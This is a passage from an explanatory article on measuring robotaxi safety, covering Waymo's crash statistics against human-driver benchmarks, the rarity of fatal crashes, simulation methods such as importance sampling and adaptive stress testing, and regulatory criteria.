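| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo has only three cases, the data support a reduction of at least 87% with 95% confidence, if the figure for human drivers is right. The estimate for injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles.

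Outside researchers reach the same conclusion with a smaller figure. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These studies cover many of the same miles, so their samples are not independent.

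Most of the remaining crashes begin with another driver's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other drivers ran into them only 40% less often.

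### Matching the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. Waymo limits both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and excludes freeways, where it has driven little so far. It weights each part of a county by how many miles Waymo's cars drove there.

The weighting matters because crash rates vary within a city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, their city average is three. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of five. If the fleet's rate is four, it is a third higher than the city average but 20% lower than the human rate for the same mix of miles.

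Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. This correction is uncertain, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because the reduction would still be about 74% without it, compared with 82% with it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The benchmark does not account for the time of day, because the mileage records contain only annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against Waymo if its cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than other traffic does, and in its favor if they drive a smaller share. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so a crash can injure fewer people. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too.

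The results also vary with the choice of outcome and benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, but IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found 4% more. Miller (2026) disputes a report by Impact NYC, which found that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Waymo had three such crashes in 271 million miles, so the for-hire cars would need a rate below about 0.2 per 100 million miles to be clearly better. That is far below the national rate for deaths alone, so the New York finding probably rests on a different count or definition.

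Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data do not list untouched human-driven cars either. One such crash happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The rule treats both groups the same way, but it favours Waymo if its cars stop in the wrong place and so cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

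### Deaths and other outcomes that remain too rare

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. If nobody had died, Waymo's record would therefore have barely passed the RAND test a few days after the June cut-off, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. In one crash from that period, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and landed in the path of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas, in August 2026, after a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

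Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the two deaths and got a higher death rate than the average he used for American drivers, 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. His arithmetic is right, but two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than that average. They are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

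The comparison also counts deaths differently for human drivers and robotaxi fleets. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. The national statistics count this as one death in 200 miles. If one of the cars is a robotaxi, the same crash counts as one death in 100 miles for its fleet. Correcting for this would raise the human benchmark and reduce the mileage a fleet needs. But Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and a benchmark for such streets might well be lower than the national one.

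The 95% drop in serious crashes also does not show that deaths have fallen by 95%. Only three Waymo crashes are in the category of serious injury or death, probably including the two fatal ones. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that this would take around 2 billion miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have 22 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with 13 or fewer would be safer with 95% confidence. A fleet with half the human death rate would have about a four-in-five chance of staying at or below 13.

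The evidence is also inconclusive for some less severe outcomes. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that chance could explain. Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies. Zoox and Tesla do not publish their driverless mileage, and Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes. China's Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data.

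Mileage is also a poor measure for failures that affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The RAND formula treats every mile as an independent test, but cars that share software, maps and a data connection can fail together. For these failures, the relevant sample size is the number of days a fleet has operated in a city. After three years without such a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it happens no more than about once a year, however many cars were on the road.

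### Finding rare failures in simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, including simulation. Simulating random driving is hardly better than driving on the road, because nearly every simulated mile is uneventful too. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and corrects for this by weighting each crash. If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulation, a simulated crash in situation x counts as p(x)/q(x) crashes. The estimated crash probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average if every situation that can lead to a crash can appear in the simulation.

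Suppose each run is a one-mile drive. On one mile in 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car hits 2% of these pedestrians. The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million. The engineer simulates 10,000 runs, half with such a pedestrian and half drawn from ordinary driving. About 100 runs end in a crash, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is

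100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 in a million

with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million runs for the same precision.

Suppose the car has a second weakness, unknown to the engineer. On one mile in 100,000, low sun blinds its camera, and it crashes in 60% of these cases. This adds 6 in a million to the crash probability, bringing the true figure to 8 in a million. Only the runs from ordinary driving can include the low sun, and the chance that at least one of them ends in such a crash is about 3%. In the other 97% of tests, the engineer reports 2 in a million, a quarter of the true figure, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The engineer cannot detect the error from the results, because the interval reflects only the crashes that occurred.

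The estimate is still correct on average over many tests. In the 3% of tests that include a crash in low sun, the crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to around 200 in a million. An engineer who runs the test once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. If every run had included a pedestrian and none had included low sun, the estimate would have been too low every time. If the simulator cannot represent glare, no choice of q will help. The correction with paired real trials from an earlier section can help only if some of those trials take place in low sun.

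Adaptive stress testing searches for such unknown weaknesses. At each step of a simulated run, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, so it learns to produce the most likely sequence of events that leads to a crash. Engineers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

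Stress testing finds an example of a failure, not a failure rate. Suppose a car takes ten steps to approach a pedestrian, loses sight of the pedestrian at each step with probability 0.1, and has a collision if this happens at least three times. The most likely failures contain exactly three losses, and each such sequence has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.05%. There are 120 of these sequences, plus others with four or more losses, so the total probability of a collision is about 7%, almost 150 times that of the one sequence stress testing would find. Stress testing complements sampling, since engineers can use it to discover a hazard such as low sun and then add that hazard to the situations they sample.

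Records of human crashes can supply situations to simulate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal failures peculiar to automated cars. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, estimates that about 95% of accidents and disengagements of automated cars happen in situations that are routine for people. A simulation based on human crashes would also have been unlikely to include the 2023 accident in which a robotaxi from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet because it pulled over after the collision.

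### New software, new cities and new weather

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on many versions of its software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a new version could be much worse than the old one. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part, and that it tests every version before release.

Resetting the mileage count for each new version would be practical for injuries, but no version would ever accumulate enough miles for a conclusion about deaths. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. If a new version keeps the current injury rate, the fleet needs only about 1.7 million miles, or three days of driving, for a 90% chance of showing that the version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.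 Even a full quarter without a death would show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

The pooled record does support some trust in how Waymo develops and releases software, but for that purpose each release counts as one test. If 20 major releases in a row had all been safer than human drivers, and each was an independent draw from the same process, up to 14% of future releases could still be less safe than human drivers, at 95% confidence. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have been the cause. Waymo did not directly address that suggestion.

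In Atlanta, a new city for Waymo, the company lists 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes on average and a 15% chance of having none. The case that Waymo is safer in Atlanta therefore rests mainly on results from other cities.

None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. If 5% of the miles in a new city were driven in snow and the fleet's death rate were 20 times higher in snow, the overall death rate would almost double. The previous section's corrections for shift help little here. Because deaths are so rare, a bound based on total variation distance is useful only if the distance is around one in a hundred million or less. A correction that assumes a limit on how much more common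 each condition becomes does not cover snow if the fleet has never driven in it.

### What regulators ask for

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required American companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many miles they drive or how many of those miles had a human driver on board. IIHS found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on between 2021 and 2024, and judged 22% of them serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. Of these, 70 involved companies other than Waymo, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies without their mileage.

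The European Union requires manufacturers to set numerical acceptance criteria for a self-driving car's remaining risk before the car can be approved. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, these criteria must take into account accident data and the performance of competent and careful human drivers. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

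Demonstrating this figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 mph that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total, so a manufacturer cannot do it by test driving before approval. The regulation also accepts evidence from simulation if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible.
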